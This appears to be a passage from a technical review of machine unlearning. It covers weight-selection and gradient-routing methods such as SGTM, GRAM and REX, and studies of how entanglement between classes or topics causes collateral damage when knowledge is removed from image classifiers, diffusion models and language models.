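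Guo and colleagues distinguish methods that select components mainly because they preserve the model's output from methods that look for a specific mechanism. This difference may be why the studies disagree. A component can affect the answer because it retrieves the fact or because it passes the fact on to the output. Blocking the second kind stops the model from giving the answer, but the fact could still reach the output by another route. Scores and tests based only on the output can't distinguish the two kinds of component.

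The kinds of knowledge also differ. Lee and colleagues' models learned the forget set in randomly chosen units, so those units had no special role beyond having changed. In a model that learned its facts in ordinary training, the components that retrieve a fact may have a distinct role that others can't easily fill. Neither explanation has direct experimental support yet, but both fit the pattern that the choice of which weights to edit makes little difference to whether a model stops giving an answer but sometimes affects how easily the answer returns.

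### Avoiding conflicts

A method can allow for shared weights by checking whether each change would harm the retained classes, instead of looking for weights that belong to the forget class. Sondej's *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on language models, gives an example of such harm. Training a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France also made it forget that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75% as strongly. The model's tendency to give the wrong answer "Paris" for Italy did not fall in the same way, and the effect was very weak in languages with other alphabets. Sondej suggests that the model was mostly forgetting how to understand the English word "capital".

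The proposed remedy, Disruption Masking, changes a weight only when the gradients of the unlearning loss and the retained loss have the same sign. As a result, a small step that lowers the unlearning loss also lowers the retained loss. The method repeats this check at every step, so the set of allowed weights keeps changing.

In the two-weight network, the clean edit lowers the first weight and raises the second. When the retained output is slightly above its target of 4, lowering either weight would bring it closer to 4, so the rule allows only the first weight to change. When the output falls slightly below 4, raising either weight would bring it closer, so the rule allows only the second to change. Small alternating steps take the weights to about (2, 2). A fixed mask that allows only one of the weights to change could not reach this point.

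The rule also limits the damage when a class cannot be removed cleanly. With the retained inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) from the earlier example, the first steps towards (2, 2) create errors on both inputs, and the retained gradient then opposes any further change to either weight. But the rule depends on the retained gradient, which may be small and noisy in a well-trained network.

A gentler alternative, A-GEM, removes only the part of the unlearning gradient that lies along the retained gradient. Sondej found that it helped, but less than Disruption Masking. Another technique repeatedly brings back the unwanted ability during unlearning so that training can keep attacking it. Combined with this technique, Disruption Masking gave results 40% better than TAR, the best existing method in the comparison. When neurons active only on the forget set were ablated, the unlearning didn't withstand further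 training. Ablating individual weights worked better than ablating neurons. In the discussion below the report, a reader objected that the retained loss had risen a lot in one comparison and that accuracy on dangerous biology questions had fallen surprisingly little. Sondej agreed that the fall was underwhelming and said the main reason was that the method still wasn't selective enough.

AlphaEdit, one of the methods Boglioni and colleagues tested, is designed to avoid conflict more strictly by restricting its edits to directions that should leave a chosen set of other knowledge unchanged. This should allow a clean removal like the one in the two-weight example, but AlphaEdit had the worst results of the four methods on email addresses. Stronger settings reduced performance on the forget and retained sets almost equally. The restriction doesn't guarantee that similar facts outside the chosen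 set will stay unchanged.

### Removing directions at each depth

The class-unlearning method DAMP, from *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, looks for directions in the activations that are specific to the class being forgotten and removes them at several depths of the network. It does not select weights to edit.

The next layer's weights can incorporate this removal. If *v* is the direction, with length 1, and W is the next layer's weight matrix, then replacing W with

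W(I − *vv*ᵀ)

makes the layer ignore *v*, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. In the toy network where a cat picture produces the activations (1, 1) and a truck picture (1, −1), suppose a neuron in the next layer has the weights (3, 1). Removing the cat direction changes them to (1, −1). The neuron's response to cats falls from 4 to 0, and its response to trucks stays at 2.

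The difficulty is deciding which part of a direction is specific to the forget class. If the cat and dog directions have a cosine of 0.9, removing the whole cat direction also removes most of the dog signal. Removing only the part of the cat direction that is perpendicular to the dog direction leaves dogs intact, but the cat signal keeps 90% of its length and now resembles a slightly weaker dog signal. Under the retraining standard, this could be close to the right result, since a network that has never learned about cats may well treat them as dogs.

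The right amount to remove probably varies with depth. Early layers mostly detect edges and colours, which a model retrained without the forget class would also need. In later layers, more of what distinguishes the forget class is likely to come from training on that class, so there is more to remove.

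## Training networks so that classes use separate weights

The unlearning methods described so far are applied after ordinary training, however many weights the classes share. Someone who expects to remove a class later could instead train the network so that its classes share fewer weights.

### Losses that separate classes

In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi and colleagues trained image classifiers to use separate weights for different classes, so that people could reuse parts of the classifiers. They added a small layer, called a mask generator, to each convolutional layer. For every image, the generator gives each kernel a number from 0 to just under 1, and the network multiplies the kernel's output by that number. A 0 switches the kernel off for that image.

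Training then adds two terms to the usual classification loss. If *m*_j is the list of these numbers for picture *j*, the terms are

cohesion loss = 1 − average of cos(*m*_j, *m*_k) over pairs of pictures from the same class,

coupling loss = average of cos(*m*_j, *m*_k) over pairs of pictures from different classes,

and the total is

L = classification loss + α × cohesion loss + β × coupling loss.

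The cohesion loss is low when all cat pictures use the same kernels, and the coupling loss is low when cats and trucks use different ones. Qi and colleagues use cosines instead of Jaccard overlap because Jaccard counts each kernel as either in or out, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Both losses are necessary. Without the cohesion loss, pictures of the same class came to use increasingly different kernels, which made the module for the whole class larger.

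On the small networks used to test CNNSplitter, which extracts modules after ordinary training, the averages were:

| | CNNSplitter | Modularizing while training |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels kept per module | 56.76% | 14.58% |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Chance overlap | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Loss of accuracy | 2.89 points | 1.13 points |

Overlap fell mostly because the modules are smaller, since the overlap expected by chance fell almost as much. The new modules still overlap nearly three times as much as random ones would. But the number of shared kernels also matters when deleting a module, and two modules now share only about 5% of the network's kernels, down from about 42%. Besides lowering accuracy, the method makes training take about twice as long.

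The accuracy figure is for the whole network with its mask generators still running. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, cut the modules out of a VGG-16 network and recombined them for tasks with two to ten CIFAR-10 classes. Without retraining, the combinations averaged 47.9% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network. Qi and colleagues' method relies on a few more passes over the data to improve the combinations' accuracy.

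Ngo and colleagues' own method, MODA, drops the mask generators and applies similar losses to the activations. Each class's module consists of the neurons that are active for at least 90% of that class's training pictures. MODA adds a third penalty, on the total size of the activations, because otherwise a neuron that is only slightly active for a class can end up in its module. Recombined without retraining, these modules averaged 94.5% on the same tasks.

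Each MODA module kept 2.7% of the network's weights, and two modules shared 1.4% on average, which is about half of each module (a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.35). The sharing is concentrated at the start of the network. Two modules share over 99% of the weights in each of the first three convolutional layers, and less than 0.15% in the last three. So even a network trained to keep its classes apart uses the same early detectors for all of them. A model retrained without cats would have such detectors too, and they may be enough for a probe to recognise cats after someone deletes the cat module's own weights.

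Lin, Zhang and colleagues applied a related idea to unlearning in *ERM-KTP* (2023). Their classifier contains an "entanglement-reduced mask", trained so that each class relies on few of the channels that other classes use. To remove a class, a second stage of training transfers the original network's knowledge of the retained classes while blocking its knowledge of the class being removed. So even though the classes are already partly separate, the method doesn't rely on deletion alone.

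### Routing digits to different neurons

These losses treat all classes alike. If developers already know what they may want to remove, they can reserve a part of the network for it. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by controlling which examples update which weights. The forward pass is unchanged, but during the backward pass a mask that depends on the example's label blocks the gradient from some parts of the network.

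Cloud and colleagues' simplest demonstration uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. This one compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradients from pictures of 0 to 4 could flow back only through the top 16 numbers, and those from pictures of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. They also penalised large values among the 32 numbers and correlations between the two halves.

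To check the result, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild all ten digits from the bottom half alone, without letting it influence the encoding. Like a linear probe, this decoder tests what information is still there. These are its average errors:

| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
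| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only digits 5–9, no penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only digits 5–9, penalty on large values | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With both routing and penalties, the decoder produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4, so the bottom half held almost no information about those digits. Neither routing nor the penalties alone produced this split.

The fifth row shows the retrained model for this task, which was trained without any images of the digits 0 to 4. Its encoding still preserves those digits just as well as the ones it was trained on, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. The split in the first row therefore removes more than is needed to match the retrained model. Cloud and colleagues call this kind of separation "unnatural" for digits and say that it takes heavy regularisation.

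Training classes to use separate weights can also reduce a network's accuracy. When the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 were split between two halves of a ResNet's last convolutional channels, the halves specialised, but accuracy fell significantly. Brief follow-up tests suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop.

### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version for language models, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. SGTM first reserves a small part of every transformer block. In their main experiments, this part was one of the 32 attention heads, which move information between words, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons in the feed-forward layer.

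Developers then divide the training text into three groups: text they are confident belongs to the topic to forget, text they are confident doesn't, and everything else. Each group gets its own treatment:

| Text | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget | Normal | Gradients of all other weights set to zero | Reserved only |
| Retained | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | Others only |
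| Unlabelled | Normal | Normal | Both |

The text to be forgotten passes through the whole model, so the reserved weights can build on grammar and general knowledge stored in the other weights. But training on this text changes only the reserved weights. The retained text trains the other weights to work without the reserved ones. After training, the developers permanently set the reserved weights to zero.

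Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations instead of the gradients of weights. This disrupts training because it also blocks the learning signal to earlier layers, and it lets the text to be forgotten change some weights outside the part of the network reserved for it.

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM on a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia. The topic to be forgotten was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with two filters applied to the data before training. The weak filter removed biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

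Each result is expressed as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training compute. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Related topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general topics because the saved compute went to training them on more general text. SGTM removed slightly more biology than either filter, but its model lost 5% on general topics and much more on related topics. The weakly filtered model, which is the retrained model here, lost only 7% on related topics.

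The SGTM model was also slow to relearn biology. Shilov and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 350 steps after SGTM, 325 after weak filtering and 350 after strict filtering. It took only 50 after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's activations on text it is meant to forget. The small drop in general ability doesn't seem to explain SGTM's resistance to relearning. Compared with less-trained filtered models that were equally good on general topics, SGTM still took about as long as weak filtering, although its biology loss fell faster at first.

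### Mislabelled text and absorption

With perfect labels, filtering does the same job with less compute. SGTM does better when some of the forget text is unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget material, and left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. A filter would have left all of these tokens in the training data. After deletion, the SGTM model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of what the unlabelled Spanish could have taught had leaked into the remaining weights.

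Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are all very small by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept.

Cloud and colleagues call the effect absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the reserved part. These features then help predict related unlabelled text, so less error remains for the other weights to correct, and they are less likely to learn the same features.

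A small example shows how this could work. Suppose the score for a Spanish word is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from the reserved weights and *b* from the others, and the target is 1. Gradient descent on the squared error changes *a* and *b* equally. If both start at zero, training on unlabelled Spanish raises each to 0.5, and deleting the reserved weights leaves half the score. But if labelled Spanish has already raised *a* to 0.9, the error is only 0.1. Training on unlabelled Spanish then raises *a* to 0.95 and *b* to 0.05, so deleting the reserved weights leaves a score of only 0.05.

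In real models the updates are unequal. Shilov and colleagues switched off all the masks in a trained SGTM model and measured how strongly new text would change each group of weights, relative to the weights' size. Spanish would mostly change the reserved weights, and English would mostly change the others. However, Spanish would change the other weights almost as strongly as English would, which is hard to reconcile with so little leakage. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

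Two of Cloud and colleagues' experiments also fit this account. In one, they reserved neurons in a 700-million-parameter model and routed only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to them. They deleted the neurons, repaired the model briefly on general text and then retrained it on two examples of virology text. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on virology and 0.032 higher on general text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the calculation reduced the virology increase only to 0.171, so the reserved neurons had learned more than those tokens.

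The other test used DEMix, which sends text labelled for forgetting through one set of feed-forward layers and all other text through another. The first set can't learn from unlabelled forget text because that text never reaches it. Deleting the first set was useful only when every forget example had a label.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage in a larger model, with 800 million parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every topic that developers may want to remove. The topics they used were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the training data was unlabelled, deleting the modules left the model as good at these topics as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while filtering left it as good as an ordinary model after 85%.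 Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but say that nobody has yet tested this explanation directly in GRAM.

### Naming the material in advance

Training a network so that classes use separate weights requires developers to know before training what they will want to remove. This rules out many ordinary requests, since developers can't know in advance, for example, which people will withdraw consent to the use of their photographs.

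Absorption partly addresses this objection, because developers need only some examples of a topic, not a complete list. They can also reserve modules for many topics and decide later which to delete. In an experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20. The model still did well on topics whose modules they kept and much worse on the others, although deletion became slightly less effective. With modules for *n* topics, one training run provides 2^*n* combinations of kept and deleted modules, but a topic that nobody thought of has no module to delete.

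Developers can also add the reserved part after training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) freezes trained models of up to 32 billion parameters and routes new learning into adapters, which are small added modules. This helps only with what the model learns after the adapters are added.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move knowledge that a model already has. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many parallel sub-networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and general text updates only the old ones, while extra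 losses train the router to send each kind of text to its own experts. After this training, the developers delete the new experts.

Deletion alone wasn't enough. On a test of hazardous biology where guessing gives 25%, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2% at first and still scored 62.9% after deletion. Jin and colleagues therefore applied a light version of RMU to the remaining weights. They then trained the models further on ordinary instructions, without any life-science examples:

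| Treatment | Score before further training | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| REX, new experts absent during further training | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, new experts present during further training, then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The last row shows what developers can achieve if they do the further training themselves. Someone who downloads the finished model doesn't have the deleted experts, so the row above is a better guide to what that person could recover. REX resists further training better than RMU alone, but more than half of the knowledge it removed came back without any biology in the training data. Putting the new experts back raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so they contained most of what the model needed, but the other weights still contained much of it too.

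### Separation without labels

Training could also make all of a network's computations more separate, without anyone choosing a topic to isolate. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) moved toward this by training small language models in which most weights had to be zero, so each neuron connected to only a few others. It then pruned the models to find the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in Python code with the right quotation mark. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

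Sparser weights made the models less capable. Larger models eased this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Two tasks can still depend on the same neurons even when their circuits are small, though small circuits would make such sharing easier to find.

### Giving up useful sharing

The other main objection is that sharing is often useful, and a network that keeps its topics separate must learn some things twice or fails to learn them. SGTM avoids part of this problem by making the sharing one-way. The reserved weights can use everything the rest of the model has learned, but the rest can't learn to depend on them.

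One-way sharing still hurts neighbouring topics. What a model learns from biology articles would help it with medicine, but removing SGTM's reserved weights removes that help too. Absorption, which catches mislabelled text, probably adds to the loss, because unlabelled medical articles also contain biology, and some of what the model learns from them may end up in the reserved weights. REX has a similar problem. Across three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in scores on a general knowledge exam, though they make up only 15% of the questions.

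Strict separation can also make the model worse at the forget topic. Even before deletion, the SGTM model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology, because biology articles could train only the small reserved part. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a model without biology, but it does to one who also wants to give trusted researchers a full version that is good at biology.

Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a looser version, which reserved more neurons and let biology text also change some shared weights. The penalty on biology was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. GRAM has a similar setting, the probability that text on a removable topic also updates the shared weights. That probability was 50% in the 800-million-parameter model, and GRAM's results were still close to those of filtering, both on the topics it removed and on those it kept.

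These settings let developers choose how much sharing to give up, but they can't remove the tradeoff. Cloud and colleagues point out that removing one ability may necessarily harm another that depends on it, and Roland and colleagues say that it may be impossible for any method to separate two abilities cleanly when they overlap substantially.

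## Does more overlap cause more damage when something is removed?

If shared structure makes removal harder, collateral damage should grow with overlap. Most tests of this prediction compare removing different things from the same network, so they can show only a correlation. Testing whether overlap causes the damage requires changing the overlap itself, which researchers did with a set of language models in September 2026.

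### Choosing what to forget

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, measured entanglement in the activations just before a network's last layer. If R is the retained set, S the forget set and φ_i the activations for picture *i*, their entanglement score is

ES = [(1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} ‖φ_i − μ_R‖² + (1/|S|) Σ_{j∈S} ‖φ_j − μ_S‖²] / [½(‖μ_R − μ‖² + ‖μ_S − μ‖²)].

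Here μ_R and μ_S are the average activations of the two sets, and μ is the average over all the pictures. The top of the fraction measures how spread out each set is, and the bottom measures how far apart their averages are. A higher score means more entanglement.

Suppose there is only one activation, with values of 0 and 2 for the retained pictures and 4 and 6 for the forget pictures. The score is 2/4 = 0.5. If the forget pictures have values of 1 and 3 instead, the score rises to 2/0.25 = 8.

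The score depends only on averages and spread, so it can be high even for sets that are easy to separate. For example, if the retained values are −3 and 3 and the forget values are −1 and 1, both averages are zero and the score is infinite, but checking whether a value is between −2 and 2 separates the sets. This could matter in practice because the average of many retained classes may lie close to the forget class.

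Zhao and colleagues sorted the training pictures by their distance from μ and took forget sets of 3,000 pictures from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, the low, medium and high sets had scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612. They then ran several unlearning methods and compared the results with a retrained model, using

(1 − d_S)(1 − d_R)(1 − d_T),

where the three *d*'s are the differences in accuracy on the forget set, the retained set and new test pictures. If all three differences are 10 percentage points, the result is 0.73.

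Every method did worse on the high-entanglement set than on the low-entanglement set. Random-label and SalUn, which train the network on wrong labels, did especially badly. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forget picture and a retained picture have similar activations, training the network to give the forget picture a wrong label also makes it give that label to the retained picture.

The paper's measure combines damage with incomplete forgetting, so a low value doesn't always mean that the network got worse on the retained pictures. The three forget sets also contain different pictures, which may differ in ways other than entanglement, such as whether the network has memorised them. The same paper finds that memorised pictures are harder to forget.

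Removing a whole class may be easy by this account. *CoUn* (2025) reports that when the forget set is every truck in the data, even just continuing to train on the other classes produces a model that nearly matches a retrained one. The paper attributes this to low entanglement between the forget and retained data.

### Forgetting one kind of fish

Removal is harder when the pictures to be forgotten share a label with pictures that should stay. Cheng, Li and colleagues studied this in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict only the group, then tried to make it forget aquarium fish. The network should stop labelling aquarium fish as "fish" but keep that label for the other four kinds. Suppressing the label is an easy way to forget a whole class, but it would not work here because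 the other four kinds would lose the label too.

These are some of their results on test pictures:

| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 90.00% | 80.00% | 85.33% |
| Further training on retained data | 62.33% | 77.83% | 83.89% |
| SSD | 33.00% | 39.25% | 67.23% |
| SCRUB | 7.00% | 54.75% | 75.42% |
| SalUn | 3.00% | 34.90% | 71.78% |
| DELETE | 0.67% | 2.83% | 82.09% |
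| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.33% | 78.17% | 81.10% |

DELETE, a method designed for removing whole classes, did almost exactly what suppressing the "fish" label would do. An average over all the retained pictures would hide the effect on the other fish, because those fish make up only four of the 99 retained classes.

The last row shows that the damage was mostly avoidable. Cheng and colleagues' method first raises the loss on aquarium fish while holding the loss on non-fish classes constant, which ruins accuracy on the other fish. It then trains the network on the other fish, but removes the parts of each update that lie along the gradients for aquarium fish and for non-fish classes.

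This projection holds the *average* loss on aquarium fish steady, but some of those pictures become easy to recognise again while others become harder, so accuracy on them gradually rises again. The method therefore also penalises changes in the whole distribution of losses. When the researchers used the same procedure to make a network forget bees and keep the other insects, test accuracy was 6.33% on bees and 80.92% on the rest.

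All the methods started from the same network, so the overlap between aquarium fish and other fish was the same each time, yet final accuracy on the other fish ranged from 3% to 78%. Overlap made damage likely for methods without special precautions, but not inevitable, at least as measured by the labels.

### Spill to the nearest class

Removal also tends to damage similar classes when they have their own labels. Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, trained a classifier on 26 object classes in four styles: photographs, sketches, clip art and paintings. They made it forget the sketches of one class, then measured similarity between classes with DINOv2, a separate image network.

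| Forgotten | Most similar retained class | Similarity | Fall in accuracy on that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Lion | 0.55 | 75% |
| Scissors | Pliers | 0.78 | 46% |
| Lion | Tiger | 0.56 | 9% |

Part of this damage was deliberate, because the training loss included a term that also pushed the network to forget retained pictures resembling the target. Without that term, forgetting sketches of tigers still lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 96.0% to 82.8%, compared with 77.9% with it. Removing the term lowered the correlation between a class's similarity to tigers and its loss of accuracy only from 0.76 to 0.63. Most of the damage therefore came from the shared network, though the version without the term also forgot less.

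Forgetting tigers damaged the lion class about eight times as much as forgetting lions damaged the tiger class, although the similarity was nearly the same in both directions. Pochinkov and colleagues found the same kind of asymmetry when they ablated neurons. Most of the correlation between similarity and damage for tigers came from lions alone, so similarity does little to predict which of the remaining classes will be damaged.

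Ahmed and colleagues also removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn with the deliberate term switched off. The other nine classes kept 98.5% of their accuracy on average, although the original network was only about 70% accurate. Removing cats raised average accuracy on the rest from 71.0% to 72.5%. Suppressing a label also raised accuracy on the remaining classes in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. Such gains can hide damage to shared features.

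*PreUnlearn* (2026) studied language models and sorted text into three layers by distance from the forget set. For every combination of model and unlearning method, the average damage was greatest in the nearest layer and smallest in the furthest. With one model and method, the damage varied by a factor of 2.15 across 100 forget sets. Removing some topics caused wider damage than removing others, and some topics were more vulnerable to damage when others were removed.

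### A limit for image generators

Image generators offer a finer test because their concepts range from isolated to heavily overlapping. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it over many steps, guided by a text prompt. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) estimate how entangled a concept is in such a model and argue that entanglement limits how cleanly any method can remove the concept.

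They recorded the activations at one layer and one denoising step, averaged over the image. A concept's region is the set of activations from all prompts that produce a picture of it, extended by a small radius ρ in every direction. For a target concept *u*, the entanglement coefficient is

κ = vol(region of *u* ∩ all other concepts' regions) / vol(region of *u*).

κ is 0 if the concept has its region to itself and 1 if other concepts cover all of it. Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so the researchers estimated κ from samples. They took the activations for "horse" prompts and counted the fraction that lay close to an activation for a related concept, such as donkey or mare. "Close" meant within the median distance between two horse activations.

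They then used STEREO, an aggressive unlearning method, to remove five concepts, one at a time. Neighbour preservation is how accurately a classifier recognises related concepts in the edited model's pictures, scaled so that the original model scores 100. The last column shows how far the activations for those related concepts moved on average.

| Removed concept | Estimated κ | Neighbour preservation | Movement of neighbours' activations |
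|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 31.96 | 75.9 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.60 | 234.2 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.71 | 233.4 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.75 | 240.9 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.81 | 257.0 |

Across the five concepts, preservation always falls as κ rises, but not in a straight line. It falls by only 4 points from castle to cat, where κ rises by 0.50, and by 26 points from cat to dog, where κ rises by 0.12. The distance the activations move is much closer to proportional to κ, at roughly 280 to 300 per unit. However, four of the five concepts have similar values of κ, so the evidence for this comes largely from the contrast between castles and animals.

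Wang and colleagues therefore tested five more concepts, from snake (κ = 0.37) to car (κ = 0.83), with four methods. Average neighbour preservation again fell steadily as κ rose, but only from 65.0 to 58.8. The correlation was negative for every method, but at −0.2 to −0.7 it was too weak to be significant with five concepts.

Their theorem is meant to explain the pattern. Suppose the edited model must produce the target with probability at most ε, whatever the prompt. Suppose also that the probability of producing a concept can't change by more than L for each unit that the activations move. A prompt that reliably produced horses must then have its activations moved by at least (1 − ε)/L. Other concepts occupy a fraction κ of the same region, so the edit moves their activations too, and the average movement γ for the other concepts satisfies

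γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If κ is above zero, no method can achieve both ε = 0 and γ = 0.

This limit is weaker than it may seem. γ measures how far activations move, which they can do without making the pictures any worse. Perfect preservation in the theorem means that the other concepts' activations don't move at all, which few edits of any kind would achieve. The argument also infers an average over prompts for *other* concepts from a fraction of the *target's* region, and these can be very different. For example, if "puppy" covered the whole "dog" region but 98 other concepts were far away, κ would be 1 while most prompts needn't be affected. The proof adds a regularity assumption to connect the fraction to the average.

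Averaged over the original five concepts, none of thirteen methods both removed the target from more than 90% of direct prompts and kept neighbour preservation above 80. But STEREO was well short of the best available tradeoff. SLD, which steers the model while it generates, blocked direct prompts about as well as STEREO and scored 58.8 on neighbour preservation, compared with 18.0 for STEREO. SLD also let the target reappear less often when prompts only hinted at it (0.5% against 3.5%). Much of the fall from 31.96 to 1.81 may therefore reflect how imprecisely STEREO removes crowded concepts, rather than damage that every method would cause.

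κ also depends on the step and the model used to measure it. For castles, it was 0.27 at the step the researchers chose, 0.77 at an earlier step, and 0.72 in a newer model, SDXL. The researchers rely only on the ranking of concepts by κ, which was more stable across layers and steps.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) proves that when a measure of the problem's hardness exceeds a threshold, no change to the weights in a single unlearning step can meet that step's targets for both forgetting and retention. Demanding more forgetting makes it harder to meet both targets. If the forget and retained data are identical, damage is unavoidable.

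### Can similarity predict which concepts suffer?

Wang and colleagues looked mainly at concepts they expected to be neighbours. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026), in *I-CARE*, instead tested every pair in three collections: 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes. They removed each item separately from Stable Diffusion with each of three methods, which produced 900 edited models. For each model, they checked what happened to the other 99 items in the collection.

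They also measured the similarity of each pair in four ways, using text, pictures, the model's activations and shared attributes such as occupation. None of the four predicted damage well across all the collections and methods. In one of the clearer cases, scenes edited with a method called SPARE, the correlation between similarity and the change in the pictures was −0.278, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

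Similarity was much better at identifying a scene likely to be among the worst affected. When the researchers removed a scene with SPARE, the scene with the most similar activations was among the five worst affected in 56 of 100 cases, compared with about five expected by chance. The overall correlation obscures this because most of the 9,900 pairs are of scenes that have little to do with each other. Small differences in similarity between these pairs don't predict damage, and the pairs far outnumber the few close ones. In Ahmed and colleagues' results for tigers, too, one close neighbour accounts for most of the correlation.

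Even this limited prediction depends on the unlearning method. With MUNBa, which did far more damage overall, the most similar item was among the worst affected only slightly more often than chance. An implementation mistake also added random variation to the results for people and scenes, because the pictures from before and after unlearning started from different random noise.

In 2.7% of cases, removing an item improved similar items significantly more than dissimilar ones. That could easily be chance, since a test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive in this direction 2.5% of the time, and the researchers checked four measures of similarity.

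### Changing the network instead

All these studies compare different concepts or pictures, which differ in many ways besides entanglement. Dogs, for example, may be harder to remove than castles because the training data contain more of them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) instead keeps the forget data and the unlearning methods the same and changes the network.

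They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and chose biology as the topic to remove, as Shilov and colleagues had done. The models differed in how much of their training used Selective Gradient Masking, which reserves a few weights for biology. One model never used it, and the others used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The method normally requires deleting the reserved weights afterwards, but they kept them because they wanted models that knew biology and kept it separate to different degrees.

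To check the separation, they sampled articles on different topics and averaged each article's final-layer activations into one list of numbers, scaled to length 1. This gave a cloud of points for each topic. They compared the clouds with three measures:

- the variance entanglement score, which is Zhao and colleagues' measure;
- maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the clouds' averages after a transformation that also makes differences in shape count;
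- sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both clouds onto many random lines and measures how far one would have to move to match the other.

In all three, biology grew more separate from the rest as the share of masked training rose. The largest change was between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an even scale. As a control, the researchers measured the separation between general topics and topics related to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, which the training wasn't meant to separate. That separation also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

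They then removed biology from every model with three methods. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology text, especially on the words the model predicts most confidently, and lowers the loss on retained text. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. RMU scrambles the activations for biology text at one layer and keeps those for retained text about the same. None of the methods used information about how the models had been trained.

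Changing a method's settings can make the model forget more but retain less, or the reverse, so the researchers tested each method at four to six settings, with five random seeds per setting. They then compared the models at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

| Method | Damage to retained text, least separated model against most separated ones | Damage to related topics |
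|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, but error ranges overlap | Same order, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

With WGA, the models fell into the same two groups as in the measurements of separation. With RMU, the model with 20% masked training was an exception and did about as well as the most separated ones. RMU also did very little damage, with an effect on the retained loss about a hundredth of WDR's, so a fourfold difference in damage may not matter much to someone who only wants to remove biology.

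This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes some collateral damage, because differences in the forget data or the unlearning method can't explain the result. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masked training may change other properties of a model.

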